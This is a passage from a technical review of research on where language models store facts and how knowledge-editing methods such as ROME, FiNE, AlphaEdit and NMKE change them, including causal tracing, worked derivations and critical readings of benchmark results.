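For inconsistent facts, erasing one wording's neurons had almost no effect on the other wordings (a generalisation of 0.04). Erasing all of them raised generalisation to 0.40, but perplexity on ordinary text more than doubled, and locality fell from 0.90 to 0.50. (The paper's text describes the fall as starting from 0.80, but its table has 0.90 for these facts.)

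The first result is good evidence against a shared core strong enough to control the answer. Erasure succeeded only about a third of the time (0.34) even on the original question, but its success rate on the reworded questions was far lower, at 0.04. For consistent facts the two rates are nearly equal, as expected if the wordings share the neurons that control the answer.

The second result is weaker evidence of where the fact is. A locality of 0.50 means that half of the unrelated answers changed, while only 40% of the rewordings came out wrong, so the erasure damaged the fact no more than it damaged everything else. The same is true of LLaMA2-7B, where 45% of the rewordings came out wrong and 48% of the unrelated answers changed. The damage was clearly greater for the fact only in GPT-2, at 60% against 30%. In the two Llama models, the higher generalisation could come simply from breaking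 the model.

### Neurons that belong to the question

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative they call query localisation. They argue that for inconsistent facts, neurons correspond to a particular question rather than to the fact, and attention selects which neurons become active. For example, two wordings of the question about the position of Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor, activate visibly different neurons, whereas two wordings of the question about Suleiman I, a shah of Persia, activate mostly the same ones.

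To support the first half of the proposal, they suppressed and amplified different sets of neurons and measured the change in the answer's probability. Changing the neurons found for the question itself had a large effect. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found for the other wordings had a much smaller effect, and changing the neurons common to all the other wordings had especially little. This last comparison is weak because an inconsistent fact by definition has few recurring neurons, and changing so few can't have much effect.

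For the second half, they identified the token positions that receive a lot of attention in a given layer and attention head, and called them "knowledge synapses". When they suppressed attention to these positions, the activations of the question's own knowledge neurons fell sharply and the correct answer became less likely. Neurons found for other wordings, and random neurons, changed little. This shows that the knowledge neurons depend on information that attention brings in. But attention is the only way for one position to receive information from another, so almost any neuron that responds to "Ireland" from a later position would depend on it. The term "selection" may therefore overstate this ordinary flow of information.

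The proposal also led to a new way of choosing neurons to edit. Instead of taking one wording's neurons or everyone's, Chen and colleagues score each neuron as

0.7 × (mean attribution score across wordings) − 0.3 × (standard deviation)

A neuron that scores 0.6 on each of three wordings gets a combined score of 0.42. A neuron that scores 1.8, 0 and 0 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.85, so its combined score is 0.17. The method edits neurons whose combined score is more than 0.3 times the highest one.

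For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, erasing these neurons gave a generalisation of 0.30 and a locality of 0.88, while reliability stayed at 0.34. Perplexity rose by 9%. The average of the three tests was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the neurons from one wording and 0.42 for those from all wordings. Replacing facts instead of erasing them gave a smaller gain, with an average of 0.46 against 0.41 and 0.43 respectively. In a trial of 100 successive edits, generalisation was 0.41, against 0.08 for the one-wording method, but locality was lower (0.39 against 0.48).

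Chen and colleagues take these gains as support for query localisation. But the method favours neurons that matter for every wording, the same idea as Dai and colleagues' filter. If the neurons for an inconsistent fact were entirely specific to particular questions, the method would find nothing useful. Its success suggests that many of these facts have some shared neurons, which a search on a single wording misses or ranks too low.

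### Other formats and other inputs

Rewording a question doesn't change the kind of answer it needs. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, also changed the format, testing the same fact with an open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, or a statement to judge true or false, among others. For each combination of fact and format, they trained on-off switches over all the model's feed-forward neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded sets of these components that were small, necessary, sufficient and specific, so that switching them off would damage that fact in that format and little else.

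In OLMo-2-7B, with facts about countries' official languages, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the country's name with placeholder tokens and restored only the selected parts' activations, which recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy. The sets for different formats were almost disjoint even when the procedure allowed them to overlap.

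This test is stronger than those on knowledge neurons because it covers attention heads and checks necessity, sufficiency and specificity together. It also qualifies the idea that neurons belong to a particular question. The researchers trained each set on five wordings and tested it on two new ones in the same format, so the sets are tied more to a kind of question than to its exact words. However, the training penalises any part that several formats share. It can show that format-specific parts exist, but it would tend to leave out shared parts even if they also contribute.

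A second experiment avoids that bias by looking at when facts appear during training. If all formats drew on one store, a model that knows a fact in one format should also give it in any other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 combinations of fact and format across the training of OLMo-3-7B, and in 47.9% of them the fact had not appeared by the predicted point. Some of these failures may come from poor skill at the format, because the researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably answered only 25% of the facts.

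An edit that removes a fact from one format may leave it in another, and the model may also recover the fact through reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts used for a format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step first.

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept both text and images about the same person, animal or object by name, by picture ("the person in the photo"), or with both. They ranked neurons by their direct contribution to the answer's score, the activation times e·vᵢ, and compared the top neurons for each kind of input. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text and image sets was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The sets for images alone and for images with names overlapped by about 0.93. In Qwen-VL,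 the text and image sets overlapped by around 0.3.

Fu and colleagues conclude that these models hold knowledge of one entity in separate pathways, so an edit made with a picture present may not change the answer to a text-only question. Their main example is FiNE, an editor that changes selected neurons. In InstructBLIP, it produced the new answer for 86.46% of questions with an image but only 68.33% of text-only questions. The gap was much wider for SERAC (99.63% against 28.10%), but SERAC keeps its edits in an external memory and never changes the original weights, so its failures aren't evidence of where the model stores knowledge.

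Their remedy, DECODE, edits the text neurons with a text question and the image neurons with an image question. In InstructBLIP it reached 96.27% on text-only questions and 91.69% on questions with an image. However, editing only the image neurons, with only image questions, was enough for the model to give the new answer to 86.72% of the text-only questions. In LLaVA, the third model, the figure was 63.88%. Edits therefore carry over from one kind of input to the other even where the top neurons barely overlap, which is hard to reconcile with separate stores.

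Some of the selected neurons also have little to do with the fact. When Fu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a rabbit breed's country of origin, a top neuron for the text question promoted "England", "Australia" and "Germany", but one for the image question promoted "hole" and "golf". The low overlap may therefore partly reflect neurons that respond to images in general. One failed DECODE edit was meant to teach the model that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The selected text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", and the edit changed how the model handled words beginning with "War" without teaching it anything reliable about the bird.

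## Rank-one editing and whether location matters

Dai and colleagues' edits to BERT changed about four value vectors per fact and produced the intended answer about a third of the time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for layers and token positions instead of individual neurons. They then used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite a whole weight matrix at the place they had found. The edits almost always worked, but later experiments found that edits in other places work about as well. This casts doubt on treating ROME's success as evidence that the search had found where the model stores its facts.

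### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the running representation at every token and layer. Each of these vectors is a hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first block. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
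3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. Restoring the state has recovered half of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a map of which states matter. The method tests whether a state is sufficient to recover the answer, but it doesn't test whether that state is necessary.

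Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 blocks, already predicted correctly. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 raised this probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

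A hidden state contains everything that earlier blocks have added, so the researchers also restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

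In another check, they restored a hidden state but held the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, while states in higher layers kept most of it. The answer must therefore depend on how the feed-forward layers in between process the subject. Holding attention fixed did not produce this pattern.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject when processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. This is a much coarser localisation than a set of knowledge neurons, since ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons.

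Individual traces also vary a lot around the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame". *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such traces, reports that for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower with the answer "Paris", the trace pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. Niu and colleagues found that feed-forward layers often have an effect near the end of the prompt too, which makes the separation between recall and copying less clear.

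### Deriving the ROME update

ROME changes the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer. Let W be this matrix, arranged so that each neuron's value vector is a column, and let k be the list of all the neurons' activations at one token. The layer's output is then Wk. (Meng and colleagues call k a key, but it is not the same as the key kᵢ of a single neuron, which consists of weights.)

The edit needs two vectors. The first, k*, holds the activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over random snippets of text placed before the subject. The second, v*, is the output that the layer should give in place of Wk*. The researchers keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a v* that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that an edit placing the Space Needle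 in Paris doesn't also stop the model from identifying it as a tower.

The last step is to find a new matrix W' with W'k* = v*. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME uses the one that changes the layer's other outputs least.

1. Let D = W' − W be the change. It has to turn the old output into the new one, so Dk* = v* − Wk*.
2. On any other input, with activations k, the output shifts by Dk. The aim is to minimise the squared length of this shift, added up over many ordinary inputs. For a single row d of D, the sum is dCdᵀ, where C is the sum of kkᵀ over those inputs. In practice, C is an estimate from Wikipedia text.
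3. Each row must minimise this sum while d·k* keeps the value that step 1 requires. The standard method for such problems, a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives Cdᵀ = λk*, so dᵀ = λC⁻¹k*.
4. Every row of D is therefore a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. With the multiples collected in a column vector Λ, D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
5. Putting this into step 1 gives Λ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) = v* − Wk*. The expression in the outer brackets is just a number, so dividing by it gives Λ.

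The result is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula from a slightly different assumption, that W is already the best fit to everything the layer has stored.

### A layer with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons with value vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). At the last token of "Ireland", their activations are k* = (3, 1), so the layer's output is 3 × (0.5, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 1). The output found by the search, v* = (−1, 6), would produce the new answer, so the required change is (−2.5, 5).

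On ordinary text, the neurons' squared activations average 2 and 1, and the product of the two activations averages 1. (Using averages instead of sums makes no difference, because the scale of C cancels out.) So C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k* = (2, −1). The dot product of (2, −1) with k* is 6 − 1 = 5, and dividing the required change by 5 gives (−0.5, 1). Each neuron's value vector now changes by its own entry of C⁻¹k* times this vector:

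| Neuron | Entry of C⁻¹k* | Old value vector | Change | New value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.5, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| 2 | −1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0) |

The new output for Ireland is 3 × (−0.5, 2) + 1 × (0.5, 0) = (−1, 6), as required. For a country with activations (1, 2), the two changes cancel, so the output stays the same. For one with activations (2, 1), the output moves by three fifths of the change made for Ireland. The edit therefore also changes the output for subjects whose activations resemble those of the edited one.

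Both value vectors changed, which is normal. ROME alters the value vector of every neuron with a nonzero entry in C⁻¹k*, and nothing in the derivation pushes entries towards zero. Even a neuron that is inactive on the subject can have its value vector changed. With k* = (3, 0), C⁻¹k* would be (3, −3), so the inactive neuron's value vector would change as much as the active one's, in the opposite direction. This opposite change cancels the edit on inputs that activate both neurons equally.

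ROME's edit is local in two senses, since it alters one layer and the change has rank one. (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank to identify the edited layer.) But in GPT-2 XL the edit can alter the value vectors of all 6,400 neurons in the layer, so even a successful edit can't show that a fact is stored in only a few of them.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). MEMIT first finds the hidden state that each fact should have at the last of these layers. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest so that each contributes a roughly equal part of the change needed to reach that state, allowing for the edits already made to lower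 layers. Large numbers of edits can still damage a model, as the title of *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) indicates.

### The CounterFact results

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts based on ParaRel. Each record has a prompt, rewordings of it, the true answer and a false answer that the edit should install. It also has prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true answer, which the edit should not change. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should not affect the model's answers about where other Seattle landmarks are.

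An edit succeeds here once the new answer is more probable than the old one, and a neighbour counts as intact if the old answer is still ahead. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer ahead | Also after rewording | Neighbours intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
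| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons barely improved on leaving the model unedited. Of the methods tested, only ROME made edits that carried over to reworded prompts and left most facts about similar subjects unchanged. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

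The researchers then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces, carried over best to reworded prompts. They took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts. But both peaks are averages over many facts, so they can't show whether each fact is easiest to edit at the layer where its own trace peaks.

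### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The researchers edited each fact with ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability after an edit, as a share of the greatest possible rise. If the probability goes from 10% to 91%, the score is 0.81/0.90, or 90%. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the researchers restore five feed-forward layers centred on a given layer.

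Facts were not reliably easier to edit at the layers where tracing found them. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

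The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to predict. Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by layer probably reflects the contrast between layer 28, where edits fail, and the other layers. The scores on rewordings are a better test because layer explains much less of their variance (27.9%). Adding tracing raises this to 30.3%, which is a larger gain than for rewrite scores but still small. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

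The high scores are the stronger evidence. An edit at layer 5 works even for facts that trace to layer 18, so its success can't show that the fact was stored at layer 5. Meng and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. But their conjecture doesn't cover edits at layer 1 or layer 25, which also scored above 96%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. This is plausible because ROME finds v* by searching for an output that makes the new answer the most probable, given everything the other layers contribute.

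### What survives in Fact Forcing

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for testing tracing, because tracing measures how the original answer comes back. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. One was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely. Knowing the fact's location should help most with this task, but tracing explained at most 0.3 percentage points more of the variance than layer choice alone.

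Fact Forcing is the task closest to tracing. The researchers add the same noise to the subject as in a corrupted run, then edit the weights so that the model still gives the true answer. For a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the edited model has to answer "Spain" even though noise obscures the university's name. Tracing and Fact Forcing have the same input and goal, and differ only in that tracing restores activations while Fact Forcing changes weights.

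When the researchers fine-tuned five layers in this task, layer choice explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. With one layer, the figures were 69.7% and 72.4%. These gains are statistically significant, so tracing measures something relevant to editing. But even in this task, which was designed to match tracing, someone choosing where to edit would do better to ignore the trace and always use an early or middle layer.

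Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, reached a similar conclusion by trying every layer for every fact with a variant of ROME. On CounterFact, the best single layer in GPT-2 XL gave 98.7% accuracy, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, the figures were 82.6% and 89.0%, while a layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.9%. So the choice of layer matters, but the best layer depends mostly on the model rather than on the individual fact.

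Tracing can still find the right region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results both pointed to early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, as in ordinary models. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

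### Good edits at random places

If an edit can override information from elsewhere, a good enough edit might work almost anywhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch tested this on truthfulness instead of individual facts, and on attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) instead of feed-forward layers. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then pushes those activations in the "true" direction.

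When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to random sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This initially made the 16 selected heads seem special. But the method computes its push from the same activations it uses to select the heads, so a head with a weak signal also gets a poor edit. The comparison could therefore reflect the quality of the edits more than the importance of the heads.

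To separate the two, they trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, rewarding the model for preferring true answers to false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads was about as effective as training the output weights of all the heads, but editing random heads was often just as effective. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked equally well, although none of the five heads separated true from false answers especially well.

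Each edit could write only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer. A "single-head" edit may therefore have used information from other heads in the layer, which slightly weakens the result. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability the model assigns to fixed answers, not the text it generates.

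The experiment still exposes a problem with a common kind of control. Dai and colleagues edited knowledge neurons and random neurons with the same fixed formula, but a trained edit to the random neurons might have succeeded where the formula failed. A fair comparison would use the best available edit at each location.

### Reversed facts and synonyms

Niu and colleagues questioned whether a ROME edit changes a fact or only the link between a particular subject and answer. They added two tests to the usual three.

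The symmetry test checks whether an edit holds when the statement is reversed. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should rank "Canada" above "Italy" as the completion of "Rome is the capital of". The synonym test checks whether the edit holds when the answer is worded differently. After an edit that changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should rank "linguist" above "philosopher" when describing him. Niu and colleagues assembled 703 facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", 234 of the form "Y is the capital of X" and 568 about fields of work.

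| Model | Edited statement | New answer on the edited prompt | Symmetry or synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | The capital of X is Y | 99.8% | 25.2% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | Y is the capital of X | 96.4% | 23.7% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | X works in the field of Y | 99.8% | 52.4% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | The capital of X is Y | 100% | 33.6% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Y is the capital of X | 100% | 33.4% (symmetry) |
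| LLaMA-2 7B | X works in the field of Y | 100% | 58.4% (synonym) |

The symmetry test is harsher than it looks because Rome is the capital of Italy, and the edit didn't target that fact. Even if the edit had fully worked, "Rome is the capital of" would have two correct completions, and "Italy" would still be a reasonable answer. The failure also follows from the formula, because k* comes from "Canada", and a prompt that begins with "Rome" produces different activations. Meng and colleagues state that their edits work in one direction and that reversing a statement takes a second edit.

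The synonym results are a clearer failure, because the subject stays the same, so the edit should take effect, and the model only has to connect linguistics with "linguist". It did so in little more than half of the cases. Rewording the subject can also undo an edit. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit that depends so much on the original wording is weak evidence that ROME found and rewrote the model's knowledge of the fact.

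### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter, but that causal tracing finds the wrong location. Causal tracing and similar methods score a part of the model by its effect on the final output. They argue that this favours the parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer in a particular format. Editing those parts may leave the parts that look up the fact intact, so another kind of question can still retrieve the original information.

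Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly, then looked for the feed-forward layers that influence the answer through those parts.

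They fine-tuned only the chosen parts instead of using ROME. They trained the model to give a new answer while keeping its other facts and its general use of language. Most of the alternatives, including random parts, had the same number of trainable weights.

Edits to the lookup layers held up better in several ways when the researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport:

- On multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the editing prompts, the model chose the new sport far more often. The accuracy exceeded that of every other choice of location by more than 40%.
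- Retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes can bring back the other half as well. With parts chosen by causal tracing, this recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for the lookup layers.
- After edits placed by output-based methods, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, they found it much less often.

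The advantage nearly disappeared when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. Perhaps an edit near the output is enough there, since it can turn "basketball" into "golf" without changing any stored facts about individual athletes. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again gave the best results on multiple-choice questions, but the retraining test was uninformative because the old answers didn't come back no matter which layers had been edited.

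These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. The two papers agree on causal tracing, since Guo and colleagues found that edits placed by output-based methods often did no better than training the whole model. But Guo and colleagues used a different way of finding a location, a different editing method and a different measure of success. They measured whether the old answer is gone, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new one appears. An override can produce the new answer from almost any layer and still leave the old one in place.

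The stricter measure is reasonable for anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and on that measure the choice of layers clearly matters. But Guo and colleagues used one set of lookup layers for all the athletes in each model, so their result shows that some layers are better places to edit sports facts. This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that layer choice matters far more than the trace of an individual fact. To show that the location of a single fact matters, a study would have to find a separate place for each athlete and check that editing there removes the old answer more thoroughly than editing at another athlete's place.

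The multiple-choice result suggests that, at least for sports facts, different question formats use some of the same early feed-forward layers. If the formats shared nothing, an edit trained on one kind of prompt could not have carried over to multiple-choice questions so well. Elhelo and colleagues, as described earlier, found almost separate sets of components for the same fact in different formats. Both results could hold if the formats share early layers but each uses its own components to produce the answer.

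## Editors that change only selected neurons

A ROME edit can alter the value vector of every neuron in a layer. Three newer editors are designed to change less. FiNE and NMKE edit only neurons that an attribution method selects, and SCAN edits neuron-like features of a separate network attached to the model. In their papers, all three score better than layer-level editors. But changing fewer weights would probably do less damage wherever those weights are in the model, so a better score doesn't by itself show that a method found the right neurons.

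### One edit with FiNE

ROME and MEMIT write an edit at the subject's name, so it can affect every question about that subject. After ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing) to avoid this. After the same edit with FiNE, the model still gave her birthplace as Seattle.

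Another of their edits changes the citizenship of Pooja Hegde, an Indian actress, from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The country of citizenship of Pooja Hegde is" and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Score each neuron by its direct contribution to the old answer, mᵢ(e·vᵢ), where e is the stored vector for "India". If the old answer has several tokens, repeat this for each one.
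3. Rank the neurons of all layers together, leaving out the last few layers, and keep the top scorers. In GPT-J, this gives about 20 neurons per fact.
4. Add a vector zᵢ to the value vector of each selected neuron, and train only these added vectors until the model answers "Terengganu".

The training minimises a sum of three terms:

−log P(new answer) + α × (change in earlier predictions) − β × log(1 − P(new answer again))

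The first term rewards the new answer. The second keeps the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt close to the original ones. The third discourages repetition, such as "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles" after an edit about the next Olympic host.

In the toy model from the first section, the Dublin neuron has an activation of 3 and a score of 3 × 1 = 3, so FiNE would select it. Suppose training finds z = (0, 1). The neuron then adds an extra (0, 3) to the running representation, which raises London's score from 3 to 7.5 and leaves Dublin's at 5. London's probability rises from 12% to 92%, and the first term of the sum falls from 2.13 to 0.08.

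FiNE changes the model's weights without adding components. In LLaMA-2, it alters about 97,000 weights per fact, compared with 45 million for ROME.

The neurons selected for Hegde's citizenship in LLaMA-2 seem to produce the word "India". The top one promotes "India", "Indian" and "Raj". The second also promotes "Indiana", so it seems to follow spelling more than geography. Nothing suggests that either neuron stores a fact about Hegde, and editing them might also change the citizenship the model gives for other Indians.

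Pan and colleagues' tests could hardly detect that, because fewer than 1% of their locality prompts change the subject. Most test other facts about the same subject, which is where layer-level editors do worst. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that MEMIT-edited models gave the new answer to a different question about the same subject 70% to 75% of the time, but to the same question about a different subject only 18% to 21% of the time.

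### The right neurons or fewer weights

Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE with random neurons in place of the selected ones, and otherwise left the procedure unchanged. These are the results on a dataset of false facts from the KnowEdit benchmark:

| Model | Method | New answer given | Also when the subject has another name | Other facts about the subject intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
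| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | FiNE, random neurons | 100% | 79.0% | 84.1% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | FiNE | 100% | 89.6% | 90.5% |

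Most of the gain in locality doesn't depend on selecting the right neurons. In LLaMA-3, FiNE beats ROME by 48.6 percentage points in the last column, and editing random neurons instead still gives a 42.2-point lead. That lead may come from changing fewer weights, or from FiNE's way of training the edit, which differs from ROME's. LoRA, which spreads its change over whole matrices, left only 17.5% of these facts intact in LLaMA-3 but 73.5% in LLaMA-2, so the amount of change probably matters but isn't the only factor.

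Selection does help an edit carry over to another name for the subject, by 11 to 30 points. Some of this gain may come from depth, because FiNE mostly selects neurons in higher layers. When Pan and colleagues restricted the selection to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, accuracy on other names was 73.7%, about the same as for random neurons, but at layer 20 it was 87.3%. Active neurons from the same layers would be a stronger control than random ones, as with Dai and colleagues' edits. On the original prompt, the edit succeeded at least 99% of the time at each of the five layers Pan and colleagues tried, much as Hase and colleagues found for ROME.

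Like T-Patcher, the method in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) adds a new neuron instead of changing existing ones. In a test on three language models, training that neuron alone was enough for typical edits.

### AlphaEdit's null space

When Pan and colleagues edited 100 to 800 facts in GPT-J, ROME performed poorly at 100 edits and scored close to zero on every measure with more edits. FiNE kept working and roughly matched MEMIT on four measures. For longer series of edits, the main layer-level alternative is AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues (2025).

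AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that have no effect on a sample of facts to preserve. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set out the mathematics. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the layer's activations for these facts. A weight change D leaves the layer's outputs for these facts unchanged if DK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit ensures this by multiplying every candidate change by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. The directions that remain are called the null space of the preserved facts. AlphaEdit then chooses the change within this space that best fits the new facts and least disturbs earlier edits.

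In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, the edit for Ireland has to change the output by (−2.5, 5) when the activations are (3, 1). Suppose the fact to preserve has activations (1, 1). The two value vectors then need opposite changes, so that they cancel for this fact. Adding (−1.25, 2.5) to the first and (1.25, −2.5) to the second works, because for Ireland the output changes by

3 × (−1.25, 2.5) + 1 × (1.25, −2.5) = (−2.5, 5)

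A second preserved fact with activations (1, 2) would rule out any edit in this layer. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but models also store many facts. AlphaEdit therefore allows edits along directions that the preserved facts barely use, so it protects those facts only approximately.

### NMKE's mask

*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Neuron-specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE), which applies AlphaEdit's update only to selected neurons. NMKE scores a neuron by amplifying its contribution to the running representation and measuring how much the log probability of the answer rises. It selects "knowledge-general" neurons, which have positive scores on many prompts, and "knowledge-specific" neurons, which have a very high score on at least one prompt. The share of neurons it selects depends on how evenly the scores are spread.

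In LLaMA-3-8B, NMKE selects between 6,072 and 7,320 of the 14,336 neurons in each of the five layers it edits. This is 42% to 51% of each layer, so its edits are not confined to a small set of neurons.

The evidence for the two types of neuron is also weak. In LLaMA-2-7B, switching off the ten top general neurons cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, while switching off ten biology neurons lowered it by about two points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, but without the general neurons the model had begun to output brackets and stray symbols. Liu, Sun and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons holds the model's knowledge, but the test shows only that those ten neurons are necessary for producing an answer at all.

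These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after a series of single edits. The three numbers are reliability, generalisation and locality.

| Dataset | Edits | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE (question answering) | 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.95 / 0.85 / 0.77 |
| ZsRE | 2,000 | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 0.71 |
| ZsRE | 5,000 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.74 / 0.59 |
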